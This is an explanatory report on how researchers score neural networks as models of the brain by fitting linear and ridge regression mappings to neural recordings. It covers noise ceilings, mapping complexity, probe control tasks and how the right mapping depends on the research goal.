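# Linear regression from model features to neural recordings, and what the resulting alignment scores can show

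## What is fitted when a model is compared with a brain?

Neuroscientists use artificial neural networks as candidate models of the brain areas that handle vision, hearing and language. These networks are programs built from layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. Engineers set the weights by training the network on a task, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. To find out whether a network represents the world as a brain does, researchers present the same pictures, sounds or sentences to both and measure how well the outputs of the network's units predict the brain's activity. The result is usually a single number, which many papers call a brain score, and researchers use it to rank networks.

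The comparison starts with a network that has learned its task without neural data. Each stimulus produces an output, or activation, in every unit of a given layer, and these activations are the features. They form a table with one row per stimulus and one column per unit. The recordings form a second table with the same rows. Each of its columns may hold the electrical pulses (spikes) that an electrode records from one neuron, or the changes in blood oxygen that functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks in one voxel, a small cube of tissue.

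The two tables don't specify which unit corresponds to which neuron, so the researcher has to supply a mapping, a function with free parameters that turns features into predicted responses. *Beyond linear regression* (Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2022) sharply distinguishes the mapping from the model of brain function. The network is meant to mimic the brain's computation and isn't trained on neural data. Researchers use neural data to fit the mapping, which isn't meant to mimic anything. Some researchers now also adjust the network on recordings, which blurs the distinction, but most studies keep the two steps separate. The score depends on both the network and the mapping, although the scientific claim is about the network.

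Ivanova and colleagues think it is almost never feasible to skip the fitting and have the network predict firing rates directly, for three reasons. First, theories are coarser than measurements, so a model may imply that a neuron fires more for a face without implying how much more. Second, researchers can't tell in advance from anatomy which neurons in a particular animal will respond to faces, so they have to use the data to find out. Third, the instruments are noisy and often indirect, which leaves an unknown step between what the neurons do and what the scanner records. Some methods, such as representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centred kernel alignment (CKA), avoid a fitted mapping by comparing which stimuli each system treats as alike, but this report is about regression, which requires one.

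Regression can predict neural responses from features, which is called encoding, or features from neural responses, which is called decoding. Most brain scores are encoding scores. *Encoding and Decoding Models in Cognitive Electrophysiology* (Holdgraf, Rieger and colleagues, 2017) writes both as weighted sums. In an encoding model, activity at time *t* is a weighted sum of the features at *t* and at a few earlier moments. In a decoding model, a feature at time *t* is a weighted sum of the activity in all channels at *t* and somewhat later, because the brain responds after the stimulus. Although the algebra is the same, a good score requires different things in each direction. An encoding model gives each neuron its own regression on all the features, so a network can score well even if many of its features don't help predict any recorded neuron.

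### From stimuli to a prediction

For example, the public benchmark Brain-Score compares image networks with recordings from two macaques that viewed 2,560 greyscale images of objects pasted onto natural backgrounds (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2018, *Brain-Score*). The macaques saw each image about 50 times, for 100 milliseconds each time. The experimenters took the average firing rate between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the image appeared, which gave one number per image for each of 168 sites in inferior temporal cortex (IT) and 88 in V4. Both areas belong to the ventral stream, the chain of regions primates use to recognise objects. IT is at the top of the stream and receives much of its input from V4.

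The researcher then runs the same images through the network and stores the activations of a layer. An early stage of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, puts out 56 × 56 × 256 values, or about 800,000 numbers per image, so most pipelines shrink the features first. Schrimpf and colleagues kept 1,000 principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. They computed those directions from a separate set of photographs, so that the compression stayed the same however they later divided the stimuli. Random projection takes less computation, because it only multiplies the features by a fixed random matrix to get a shorter list of numbers. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) projects to 30,000 dimensions this way. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) projects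 to 5,919, a number taken from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem on how many random dimensions are enough to nearly preserve the distances between stimuli.

The blood response measured by fMRI lags neural activity by several seconds. *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025), a tutorial on the method, handles this lag by copying the features at several delays. With one scan every two seconds, the response at 30 seconds becomes a weighted sum of the features at 22, 24, 26, 28 and 30 seconds. Every voxel gets a separate weight for every feature at every delay, so researchers don't have to assume that the blood response has the same shape throughout the brain, but the regression has five times as many weights. *Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain* (Moussa and Toneva, 2025) uses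 a similar method for people listening to stories, with a ten-second window. When the stimuli are separate pictures or short clips, researchers often estimate one response size per stimulus beforehand, so the regression needs no delays.

Now comes the fit. The researcher sets some stimuli aside for testing and uses the rest for training. For one neuron, write xᵢ for the features of training stimulus *i* and yᵢ for the response to it. Ridge regression looks for the weights *w* and the constant *b* that make the following sum as small as possible:

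Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ − b)² + α‖w‖²

The left-hand part is the squared error of the predictions. The right-hand part is a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, and α sets how much it counts. Without the penalty the problem often has no unique answer. Given 30,000 features and 2,000 training images, endless sets of weights will typically reproduce the training responses exactly, noise included, and most of them predict new images badly. The penalty picks out small weights, and it shrinks them hardest along directions in which the features barely vary. (The raw number of weights therefore overstates the flexibility of the fit, for which statisticians use a different count, the effective degrees of freedom.)

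Ridge regression also has a closed-form solution. If the columns of the feature table X and the responses y have mean zero, then w = (XᵀX + αI)⁻¹Xᵀy, where I is the identity matrix. The inverse takes the most computation, but it involves only the features, so all voxels can share it. *Contrastive learning to fine-tune feature extraction models for the visual cortex* gives this as a reason for the method's popularity in fMRI, where a typical scan at 3 tesla has about 100,000 voxels.

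Schrimpf and colleagues found ordinary linear regression slow and not robust enough with so many features, so they used partial least squares instead. This method finds a few directions in feature space, 25 in their case, that vary together with the neural responses, and regresses only on those. Like α in ridge regression, the number of directions controls how closely the regression fits the training data. Using more directions gives a closer fit but increases the risk of fitting noise.

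Researchers must choose α without using the test stimuli, usually by cross-validation within the training set. For each candidate α, they fit the weights on part of the training stimuli, predict the responses to the rest, and repeat this with other splits. They then keep the α that predicts best. Höfling and colleagues try 19 values between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁹, leaving out one stimulus at a time.

The researcher then uses the fitted mapping to predict the responses to the test stimuli and compares the predictions with the measurements. Most papers use the Pearson correlation *r*. Some, including Höfling and colleagues, use the coefficient of determination R², which is stricter. If the predictions rise and fall exactly with the responses around the same mean, but with half the amplitude, the correlation is 1 and R² is 0.75. Researchers then combine the scores for hundreds of neurons into one number.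 Schrimpf and colleagues take the median over the neurons of an area and then the mean over several divisions into training and test images, while Gokce and colleagues average within each region.

### The noise ceiling, and two ways to divide by it

A neuron's response to the same picture varies from one presentation to the next, and no model that works from the picture alone can predict this variation. Even a perfect model's predictions would therefore have a correlation below 1 with the recorded responses, and the noise ceiling is an estimate of that correlation.

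The measured response can be treated as a signal determined by the stimulus plus noise. The signal's share of the variance is the reliability of the recording, which is close to what Dupré la Tour and colleagues call explainable variance. A perfect model would predict the signal exactly, and its correlation with the measured response would equal the square root of the reliability. Researchers can estimate the reliability by splitting the repetitions of each stimulus into halves, averaging each half and correlating the averages. This correlation is too low because each half contains only half the data. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects it by converting a correlation of *c* between halves into 2c/(1 + c) for the full set.

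Suppose a neuron's split-half correlation is 0.47. The corrected reliability is then 0.64, and the ceiling on the correlation is its square root, 0.80. If a network with a fitted mapping reaches a held-out correlation of 0.50, its score is 0.50/0.80, or 0.63, as a ratio of correlations and 0.25/0.64, or 0.39, as a ratio of variances. Both scores are correct and describe the same predictions, but the first suggests a fairly good model and the second a model that misses most of what there is to explain, so a paper must state which it reports. Dividing the correlation of 0.50 by the reliability of 0.64, without taking the square root, is a mistake that inflates the score to 0.78.

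Published papers normalise their scores differently. Gokce and colleagues report normalised correlations. *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (Yamins, Hong and colleagues, 2014) reports a percentage of explainable variance. Moussa and Toneva divide a Pearson correlation by a noise ceiling that they describe as the maximum explainable variance, so a reader cannot tell from the wording which ratio they report.

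Ceilings also differ greatly between kinds of recording. The table gives figures from Gokce and colleagues, who applied the same procedure to several public datasets. EEG and MEG record neurons' electric and magnetic fields from outside the head. The last column gives the normalised correlation, averaged over subjects and regions, for a linear mapping fitted to all the available training data.

| Recording | Training stimuli per subject | Test stimuli | Repetitions of each test stimulus | Average noise ceiling | Normalised linear score |
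|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macaque spikes (TVSD) | 22,248 | 100 | 30 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Human fMRI (Natural Scenes Dataset) | about 9,000 | about 1,000 | 3 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Human fMRI (THINGS) | 8,640 | 100 | 12 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Human MEG (THINGS) | 22,248 | 200 | 12 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Human EEG (THINGS-EEG2) | 16,540 | 200 | 80 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Human EEG (THINGS-EEG1) | 22,248 | 200 | 12 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

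Most of these experiments repeat the test stimuli, because averaging the responses makes the measurement more reliable, and use the remaining recording time to show many different training stimuli. Low ceilings call for some caution, because dividing by 0.30 more than triples both the raw correlation and any error in it. The ceiling is also an estimate from limited data. A raw correlation of 0.15 gives a score of 0.50 if the ceiling is 0.30 and 0.60 if it is 0.25. Partly for this reason, researchers discard the least reliable recordings before scoring. Gokce and colleagues drop fMRI voxels with a noise ceiling below 10 per cent, and they keep only the ten participants with the highest ceilings from the 50 in THINGS-EEG1. Their scores therefore describe only the parts of the brain and the participants that were measured well.

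### Which layer?

A network has many layers, and researchers usually have no firm prediction about which one corresponds to V4 or IT, so they commonly fit a mapping from each layer and keep the best. Like the choice of α, this choice uses neural data and carries the same risk. If researchers try 15 layers on the test stimuli and report the highest score, that score will be partly due to luck. Gokce and colleagues avoid this by dividing the training stimuli into five parts, scoring every layer on each part in turn, averaging over subjects, and choosing one layer per region before using the test set.

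The layers that best predict each brain area tend to follow the order of the areas. In the network that *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* examines, layers from the first half predict V4 better and layers from the second half predict IT better. According to *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks*, V4 usually matches a higher layer than V1, the first visual area of the cortex. But the two areas matched the same layer when the network was untrained or had learned to detect edges, solve jigsaws or find vanishing points. All these networks shared an architecture, so depth alone does not produce the ordering.

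Some authors report a score for every layer, which shows differences between layers that the best layer's score alone would hide. Moussa and Toneva did this for speech networks and found that the upper-middle layers predicted the brain's high-level language regions best, while the last layers predicted them about as badly as the first layers did.

### From receptive fields to benchmarks

This kind of regression is much older than the network models. Physiologists have long described a sensory neuron by its receptive field, a set of weights over the stimulus. The predicted response is a weighted sum of the pixels in an image or the frequencies in a sound. A classic way to find the weights is to average the stimuli that came just before a spike. *Receptive Field Inference with Localized Priors* points out that this average, once corrected for correlations within the stimulus, is equivalent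 to linear regression.

Linear regression on raw stimuli works only near the sense organs. Holdgraf and colleagues note that a weighted sum of the sound-pressure wave can predict the activity of auditory nerve fibres but does much worse further up, because the brain has by then transformed the signal nonlinearly. Researchers therefore applied a nonlinear transformation to the stimulus first and regressed on the result. For hearing, they turned the wave into a spectrogram, which shows the energy at each frequency over time. For early visual cortex they used Gabor wavelets, filters that respond to edges of a particular position, size and orientation, and for higher visual areas they used labels for the objects and actions in a scene. In these linearised models, the researcher fixes the nonlinear features in advance and fits only a linear map from them to the brain recordings. A linear fit needs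 little data and computing, and its defenders also give theoretical reasons for using it.

Hand-designed features had predicted V4 and IT poorly. In 2014, Yamins and colleagues instead took features from an image network. They searched for a network that was good at recognising objects and found one with four layers and 1,250 outputs, which they had optimised on images of different objects from those the monkeys saw. They used neural data only to fit the final linear weights. For each of 168 IT sites they fitted a "synthetic neuron", a weighted sum of network outputs, and tested it on new images. The top layer accounted for 48.5 per cent of the explainable variance at the median IT site (about 0.70 as a ratio of correlations), nearly double the best of the earlier models. The layer below it accounted for 51.7 per cent in V4. A hypothetical model with perfect knowledge of the object categories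 did clearly worse in IT and explained almost nothing in V4, so sorting images into categories does not by itself explain the network's success.

Brain-Score turned the procedure into an ongoing competition in which anyone could submit a network and receive a rank. Schrimpf and colleagues scored dozens of networks on V4, IT and how closely their errors resembled people's, then averaged the three results. The method spread to language at about the same time. In *Disentangling Syntax and Semantics in the Brain with Deep Networks*, Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2021) fitted ridge regressions from the language model GPT-2 to the fMRI responses of 345 people listening to stories. They used "brain score" to mean the held-out correlation itself.

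The procedure has changed little since, but the scale of the fitting is new. In 2026 Gokce and colleagues applied it to more than 600 image networks and eight datasets, again with ridge regression, held-out correlation and a noise ceiling. Where they skipped the random projection, their linear mappings had 230 million parameters on average. Scores kept rising roughly with the logarithm of the number of stimuli used to fit the mapping, even though the network stayed the same.

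## How restrictive is a linear mapping?

Researchers usually describe linear mappings as simple, even though some have hundreds of millions of weights. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that critics have called linear mappings in neuroscience both too permissive and needlessly restrictive. Both criticisms have merit, because a linear mapping can form almost any weighted sum of the features it receives but can't make new nonlinear features from them.

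### A response that linear regression misses

Suppose a network has two features, a and b, which vary independently across the stimuli and are symmetric about zero, so that each value is as common as its negative. A neuron responds with a² + b², without noise. The features determine the response completely, but a linear mapping from a and b explains none of its variation. For every stimulus with a = 2, there is an equally common one with a = −2 and the same response, so a is uncorrelated with the response. The covariance between them is E[a³] + E[a]E[b²], where E is the average over stimuli, and symmetry makes both terms zero. The same holds for b. The best weights are therefore zero, and the mapping predicts the same value for every stimulus, the neuron's mean response. If the network's features were a² and b² instead, a linear mapping with a weight of 1 on each would predict the neuron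 perfectly.

Textbooks use the same formula as an approximation for complex cells in V1, which respond to an edge of a certain orientation anywhere within a small region. Here a and b are the outputs of two edge filters, one shifted slightly from the other. A network layer that contains only the filters would score zero on an ideal cell of this kind, and a later layer that squares their outputs would score 1. A more flexible mapping could do the squaring itself, so the two layers could score the same.

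The failure also depends on the stimuli. If a and b are spread evenly between 2 and 4, squaring is nearly linear over that range, and a linear mapping from a and b explains more than 99 per cent of the variance. A network can therefore get a high linear score without computing the neuron's nonlinearity if the experiment doesn't include stimuli that expose the difference.

### Rotating, stretching, mixing and discarding

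A linear mapping can ignore a feature by giving it a weight of zero, amplify a faint feature with a large weight, and add features together. The same predictions therefore remain available when the feature table X is multiplied by any invertible matrix A, which rotates, stretches or mixes the features without losing any of them. If the weights *w* gave the predictions X*w* before, the weights A⁻¹*w* now give XAA⁻¹*w*, which equals X*w*. For example, one network might have the features a and b, and another a + b and a − b. Predicting a neuron that responds to a alone takes weights of 1 and 0 on the first network's features and ½ and ½ on the second's, and the predictions are identical. If the fit has no penalty on the weights and there are enough stimuli for the best fit to be unique, the two networks get the same score. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network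 Representations Revisited*, point out that this invariance applies only to the features used for prediction, and that mixing the responses to be predicted can change the score.

Ridge regression penalises squared weights, so its predictions depend on the scale of the features. Rotating the features preserves the length of the weight vector and leaves the penalty and predictions unchanged, but stretching them can change both. Suppose a neuron responds with a + b, where the features a and b are uncorrelated and each has a sum of squares of 10 over the training stimuli. With α set to 10, ridge regression gives each feature a weight of ½, so the predictions are half the right size but correlate perfectly with the responses. If feature b is then divided by ten for every stimulus while the responses stay the same, an unpenalised fit would simply multiply its weight by ten. The ridge penalty discourages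 such a large weight, so b almost disappears from the predictions, and their correlation with the responses falls to 0.72. A smaller α would restore the correlation here, but with noisy recordings it would also let more noise into the weights. Standardising every feature to the same variance, a routine step before regression, also stretches the features, so it can change a network's ridge score even though the network is the same.

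Researchers disagree about whether a similarity measure should depend on scale. Kornblith and colleagues think it should. They found that networks with the same architecture, trained from different random starting weights, develop similar large principal components. Gradient descent, the usual training method, also learns fastest along directions of large variance. A measure that ignores scale would give two networks that match only in their largest components the same score as two that match only in their smallest. These arguments concern comparisons between networks, and applying them to brains requires assuming that directions of large variance in a brain area's activity matter more than directions of small variance.

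Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, argue for ignoring scale, at least when researchers read properties out of language models. They prove that if two language models give identical scores to every possible output, their final-layer activations differ only by an invertible linear change, plus a constant shift where the output step allows one. The proof assumes that the activations and the output weights use every dimension of the layer. Since nothing in the models' behaviour favours either set of coordinates, they want a family of readout functions that works equally well in both. They prove that the only finite-dimensional families that qualify are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear functions are the degree-1 case, and allowing degree 2 adds functions such as a² + b². With 4,096 features, however, a full degree-2 polynomial has about 8.4 million coefficients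 for each neuron, compared with 4,097 for a linear function. The theorem concerns which functions are available and doesn't cover penalties that favour some of them over others, so ridge regression depends on the choice of coordinates even though the family of linear functions doesn't.

### More features than images

With 4,096 features and 1,000 training images, fitting one neuron means solving 1,000 equations in 4,096 unknowns. Unless some image's features are a weighted sum of the other images' features, an exact solution exists for any list of 1,000 responses, including random numbers. An unpenalised fit to the training data therefore can't distinguish a good model of the neuron from a bad one. Kornblith and colleagues prove more generally that any similarity measure unaffected by invertible linear transformations gives the same value to all representations whose rank equals the number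 of stimuli, so it can't distinguish between sufficiently wide networks.

Solutions that fit the training images exactly can make different predictions for new images, so the test score depends on which solution the fitting procedure selects. A very small ridge penalty selects the one with the smallest weights, and this can work well. In *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023) regressed recordings from visual cortex on whole layers with α at 10⁻¹⁴, which is practically no penalty. They still ranked networks in much the same order as Brain-Score's partial least squares.

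### Effective degrees of freedom

To calculate a ridge mapping's effective degrees of freedom, take the principal components of the features and write λᵢ for the sum of squares of the training features along the *i*-th of these directions. These numbers are the eigenvalues of XᵀX when the features have mean zero. Along each direction, an unpenalised fit would reproduce the matching part of the training responses in full, while ridge regression keeps only the fraction λᵢ/(λᵢ + α). The effective degrees of freedom are the sum of these fractions:

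df(α) = Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + α)

*Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) explains that a direction counts as nearly 1 if its eigenvalue is far above α and as nearly 0 if it is far below. The table shows this calculation for four features with eigenvalues of 100, 10, 1 and 0.1.

| Eigenvalue | Fraction kept, α = 0.01 | Fraction kept, α = 1 | Fraction kept, α = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
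| 100 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| **Effective degrees of freedom** | **3.90** | **2.49** | **0.60** |

With α = 1, the mapping has four weights but about 2.5 degrees of freedom. *Designing for Prediction* (2026) shows that the unpenalized constant *b* adds exactly one more.

The sum can also be read as a measure of how closely the fit follows the data. Changing the measured response to one training stimulus by one unit and refitting shifts the prediction for that stimulus. Adding up these shifts over all the training stimuli gives the effective degrees of freedom. According to *Implicit Regularization Paths of Weighted Neural Representations* (2024), the total cannot exceed the number of features or the number of stimuli, whichever is smaller. A mapping from 4,096 features fitted on 1,000 images therefore has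 at most 1,000 degrees of freedom for each neuron, and usually far fewer once cross-validation has set α.

Linear mappings thus vary widely in flexibility. Four eigenvalues of about 27.8 have the same total as the four in the table, but with α = 1 they give 3.9 degrees of freedom instead of 2.5. The same penalty can therefore produce mappings of different flexibility for two networks with the same number of features and the same total variance. If the researcher chooses α separately for each neuron, flexibility also differs between neurons within one network.

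### Predicting binary digits from decimal ones

With this much freedom, a linear mapping can predict responses fairly well from features of the wrong kind. Popov, Ostarek and Tenison (2018) use simulations to argue this in *Practices and pitfalls in inferring neural representations*. In one, the stimuli were the whole numbers from 0 to 99,999. Each number's five decimal digits served as features, and its 17 binary digits represented the activity of 17 voxels. The researchers fitted a linear regression on 90 per cent of the numbers and used it to predict the binary pattern of each remaining number. They then ranked the binary patterns of all the test numbers by how close they were to each prediction. On average, the correct pattern ranked above 70 per cent of the alternatives, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

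The average success comes mostly from binary digits that happen to track the size of the number. The leading binary digit marks only whether the number is at least 65,536, which the leading decimal digit predicts well, so a weighted sum of the decimal digits explains about two thirds of that binary digit's variance. The last binary digit marks whether the number is odd. A weighted sum explains only about 3 per cent of its variance, because the number alternates between even and odd as the last decimal digit rises.

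The simulation proves that predicting responses above chance from a set of features doesn't show that the responses encode those features. Binary and decimal notation are different codes, but the regression succeeded because they are systematically related. Linear prediction can still help to compare codes, however. The simulation contained no noise, so the right features would have ranked the correct pattern first every time, and 70 per cent is far short of that. When the two codes differed only in the symbols for the digits, the same procedure was perfect. Popov and colleagues therefore recommend testing rival feature sets against each other and checking how close the best one comes to the noise ceiling.

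Even a score at the ceiling wouldn't show which features a neuron encodes. Suppose a neuron fires in proportion to the number. The number is a weighted sum of its decimal digits, with weights of 10,000, 1,000, 100, 10 and 1, and also of its binary digits, with powers of two as weights, so both feature sets predict the neuron perfectly. *Representational models* (Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte, 2017) makes the general point that infinitely many feature sets span the same space, so an encoding model can't single out one of them. A prior on the weights, which is one way to interpret the ridge penalty, narrows the choice but doesn't make it unique, since rotating the features, for instance, leaves the ridge predictions unchanged.

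### Three measures of complexity

Because linear mappings differ so much, Ivanova and colleagues propose that researchers estimate how complex each mapping is instead of classifying it as linear or nonlinear. They discuss three measures of complexity.

The easiest way to measure how restrictive a mapping is would be to count its free parameters. Standard criteria such as Akaike's score a mapping by the accuracy of its predictions, minus a penalty for each parameter. But a small neural network can usually express more functions than a linear mapping with the same number of parameters. The count is also the same for a mapping that uses three features and one that uses 500, if both were fitted with the same candidate features. Effective degrees of freedom correct the count for ridge regression, but nonlinear mappings have no equally simple formula.

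Minimum description length is the number of bits needed to write the mapping down in an agreed code. A mapping with 1,000 weights of 16 bits each takes 16,000 bits to write in full. If only ten weights differ from zero, listing their positions, at about 10 bits each, and their values takes about 260 bits. Description length therefore reflects sparsity, which a parameter count misses. However, as Ivanova and colleagues acknowledge, someone has to choose the code, and choosing a code amounts to deciding in advance which mappings are probable. Description length also depends on the coordinates in which the researcher writes the mapping. If the researcher rotates the features, the same predictions will generally need all 1,000 weights and 16,000 bits again.

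Sample complexity is the number of training examples a mapping needs to reach a given accuracy. Researchers can rarely calculate it in advance, but they can estimate it for any kind of mapping from a learning curve, which plots accuracy on test stimuli against the number of training stimuli. The curve also helps show whether a mapping failed for lack of data or because the features were wrong. Ivanova and colleagues complain that few studies report such curves. Sample complexity doesn't necessarily reflect how much a mapping can express, because a very flexible mapping may need few examples if its built-in assumptions suit the data.

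*Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (Antonello, Vaidya and Huth, 2023) reports a learning curve for a linear mapping. Three people each listened to about 95 stories over 20 hours of scanning, and the researchers used ridge regression to predict the fMRI responses from features of a small language model, OPT-125M, training on growing subsets of the stories. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of the number of stories, improving by 122 per cent with each tenfold increase. It was still rising at the full set of stories, so the final score understated what a linear mapping from those features could achieve. *Applicability of scaling laws to vision encoding models* (Matsuyama, Sasaki and Nishimoto, 2023) reports a similar curve for pictures, with up to 8,779 training samples per person.

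Antonello and colleagues also varied the language model. Larger models predicted the brain better, up to about 30 billion parameters, and then the gains stopped. The researchers suspect that the regression caused this plateau. They entered each feature at four delays, so a 30-billion-parameter model with 7,168 features per layer needed 28,672 weights per voxel, fewer than the 33,000 data points, while the 66-billion-parameter model needed more, at 36,864. Consistent with this, extra data helped the 30-billion-parameter model more than the smallest one. However, the 30-billion-parameter model also predicted the brain better than the smallest one when the researchers fitted the regression to a single story, with roughly 350 data points for 28,672 weights. The number of weights evidently doesn't determine by itself how much data a ridge regression needs.

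A learning curve reflects the features as well as the mapping. In *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG*, Vaidya, Antonello and Huth (2026) compared a speech network with copies adjusted to predict people's fMRI responses. The adjusted features predicted better at every dataset size, and their curve rose faster, even though the adjustment adds parameters and so might be expected to help only with plenty of data. The researchers had tightly restricted the adjustment, which probably helped. To compare two kinds of mapping by their learning curves, researchers therefore have to give both the same features.

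Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, connect description length to the learning curve. Suppose a sender transmits the neural responses in batches, and both sender and receiver know the features and refit the mapping after every batch. Each new batch takes few bits if the current mapping predicts it well. The total number of bits is the area under the curve of prediction error against training data. Both this total and the error at any one dataset size depend on the amount of data, and more data can reverse the ranking of two feature sets if their curves cross. Whitney and colleagues prefer to set a target error and measure how much data the mapping needs to reach it, though this requires deciding which error is low enough.

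### The same dispute about language models

Researchers who study language models have had a similar argument about probes, which are small classifiers that decode a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. A powerful probe may learn the task on its own instead of revealing what the model represents, while a weak one may miss information that is encoded nonlinearly. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) therefore treats a linear probe's failure as evidence about the format of the information, not as proof that the information is absent.

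In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested how much a probe can learn by itself. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "table" might always count as tag 17, and trained the probe to predict the tags. On parts of speech, the real task, a linear probe reached 97.2 per cent accuracy and a small neural network 97.3. The linear probe also memorised many of the random tags, reaching 71.2 per cent, but the neural network reached 92.8. Selectivity, the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the random tags, was 26.0 for the linear probe and 4.5 for the neural network. Shrinking the neural network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy on the real task, so much of the difference in selectivity came from the network's size.

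Selectivity can also change conclusions about the language model. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes individual words easier to recognise, which helps a probe memorise their tags.

That explanation points to a weakness of the control task, which *Probing via Prompting* (2022) discusses. The task is supposed to measure only the probe, but random tags are easier to learn from a representation in which words are easy to recognise. The paper's own probing method scored 74.48 per cent on random tags and so looked unselective, although other tests in the paper indicated the opposite.

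Researchers still use control tasks and adapt them to the shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a language model's written reasoning will recover the correct answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising a state's position alone. To rule this out, the study trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls.

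The original control task doesn't transfer directly to brain scores for pictures. It relies on words recurring, so that a probe that has memorised the tag of "table" is correct whenever "table" appears in the test. Test pictures are new, so a mapping trained on random responses would score about zero however flexible it was, and the control would not reveal its flexibility. A version of the control could work in experiments with stories, where common words recur.

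Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, unrestricted nonlinear mappings can match any network to any algorithm. They studied a test of whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. The researcher maps the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, changes one variable, and checks whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues achieved a perfect match even for language models with random weights, which can't do the task. They see no principled way to decide how much added complexity a given gain in accuracy justifies. However, the mapping needed for a perfect match became simpler as a language model was trained, so complexity still distinguished trained from untrained models when accuracy no longer did.

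## For which research goals is a linear mapping the right choice?

Researchers who compare networks with brains mostly fit linear mappings by default. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) found that 22 of 25 recent studies comparing language models with brain recordings used the encoding approach, which the paper describes as training a linear mapping. Ivanova and colleagues think that relying too much on linear mappings has held neuroscience back. They conclude that few research goals require linearity, and that the right mapping depends on what the researcher wants to find out.

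Linear mappings are popular partly because they need little data and computation. Larger datasets and cheaper computing have weakened this reason, but many researchers also give theoretical ones. They say linear mappings allow a fair comparison of feature sets, because a more powerful mapping might hide the differences. They find linear mappings easier to interpret, because each feature has its own weight. They also consider them biologically plausible, because a neuron in the next brain area could also take a weighted sum of the activity it receives.

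Ivanova and colleagues reply that accuracy, interpretability and biological plausibility each cover two or three more specific goals, which call for different mappings.

| Goal | Example of a question | Mapping it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Test whether features are relevant | Does V1 carry information about an imagined scene? | Any that predicts new data above chance |
| Compare feature sets | Does an early or a late layer better predict IT? | One of limited flexibility, often linear |
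| Build the most accurate model | Can a simulation replace some experiments? | Any, as flexible as the data allow |
| Examine single weights | How much does the feature "face" contribute to a voxel? | Linear, preferably with few non-zero weights |
| Test correspondence between representational spaces | Do a network and IT match up to a linear change? | The one that the hypothesis specifies |
| Describe a feature set as a whole | Do phonological features predict an area? | Any |
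| Simulate readout | Could the next area extract an object's category from IT? | A decoder that resembles the receiving neurons |
| Model the measurement | How does neural activity change the fMRI signal? | One that includes known properties of the signal |

### When any mapping will do

If researchers only want to know whether neural data contain information about certain features, the mapping can take any form as long as it predicts held-out data better than chance. This is a weak requirement. As the simulation with decimal and binary digits showed, features can predict responses above chance even if the responses encode something else. The form of the mapping also doesn't matter in much clinical work. For example, a doctor who wants to know whether a patient's mild cognitive impairment will become Alzheimer's disease within a year needs an accurate prediction, whatever function produces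 it.

Other researchers want the most accurate model they can build, so that they can run thousands of simulated experiments, refine a hypothesis and test only the critical predictions in a living brain. The simulated experiments are trustworthy only if the model's predictions come close to the noise ceiling. The features don't have to mean anything, and could even be raw pixels. Han, Cho and colleagues (2025) had such simulations in mind in *Mind the Gap*, where they used a small neural network to predict fMRI responses from the combined features of a language model and a speech model.

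Even when a research goal allows a flexible mapping, a linear one may predict just as well or better. In *Retrieval-Based Brain Decoding by Alignment, not Complexity* (2026), linear mappings consistently outperformed shallow nonlinear ones at decoding fMRI. The paper's explanation is that the fMRI signal is already close to a linearised version of the underlying neural activity.

A researcher may also want only to name the kind of features an area reflects. Any mapping is acceptable for this goal too, as long as someone can describe the features. In practice, though, this goal is hard to separate from comparing feature sets. *Probing artificial neural networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021), a companion paper about language models, gives an extreme example. A feature set containing every letter of every word in a sentence would almost certainly predict a language model's activations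 better than syntactic labels would, but it would reveal little about what the activations represent. Similarly, finding that phonological features predict an area's responses is informative mainly if rival features predict them less well.

### How a powerful mapping turns an early layer into a late one

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an early or a late layer of an image network better predicts IT. The network computes the late features h₂ from the early features h₁, so h₂ = g(h₁), where g is the layers in between. If f is the best mapping from the late layer to a neuron, then applying g followed by f to the early features gives exactly the same predictions, because f(g(h₁)) = f(h₂). If the mapping class contains this combined function, the best mapping from the early layer is at least as good as f, and the comparison can't show that the late layer is better.

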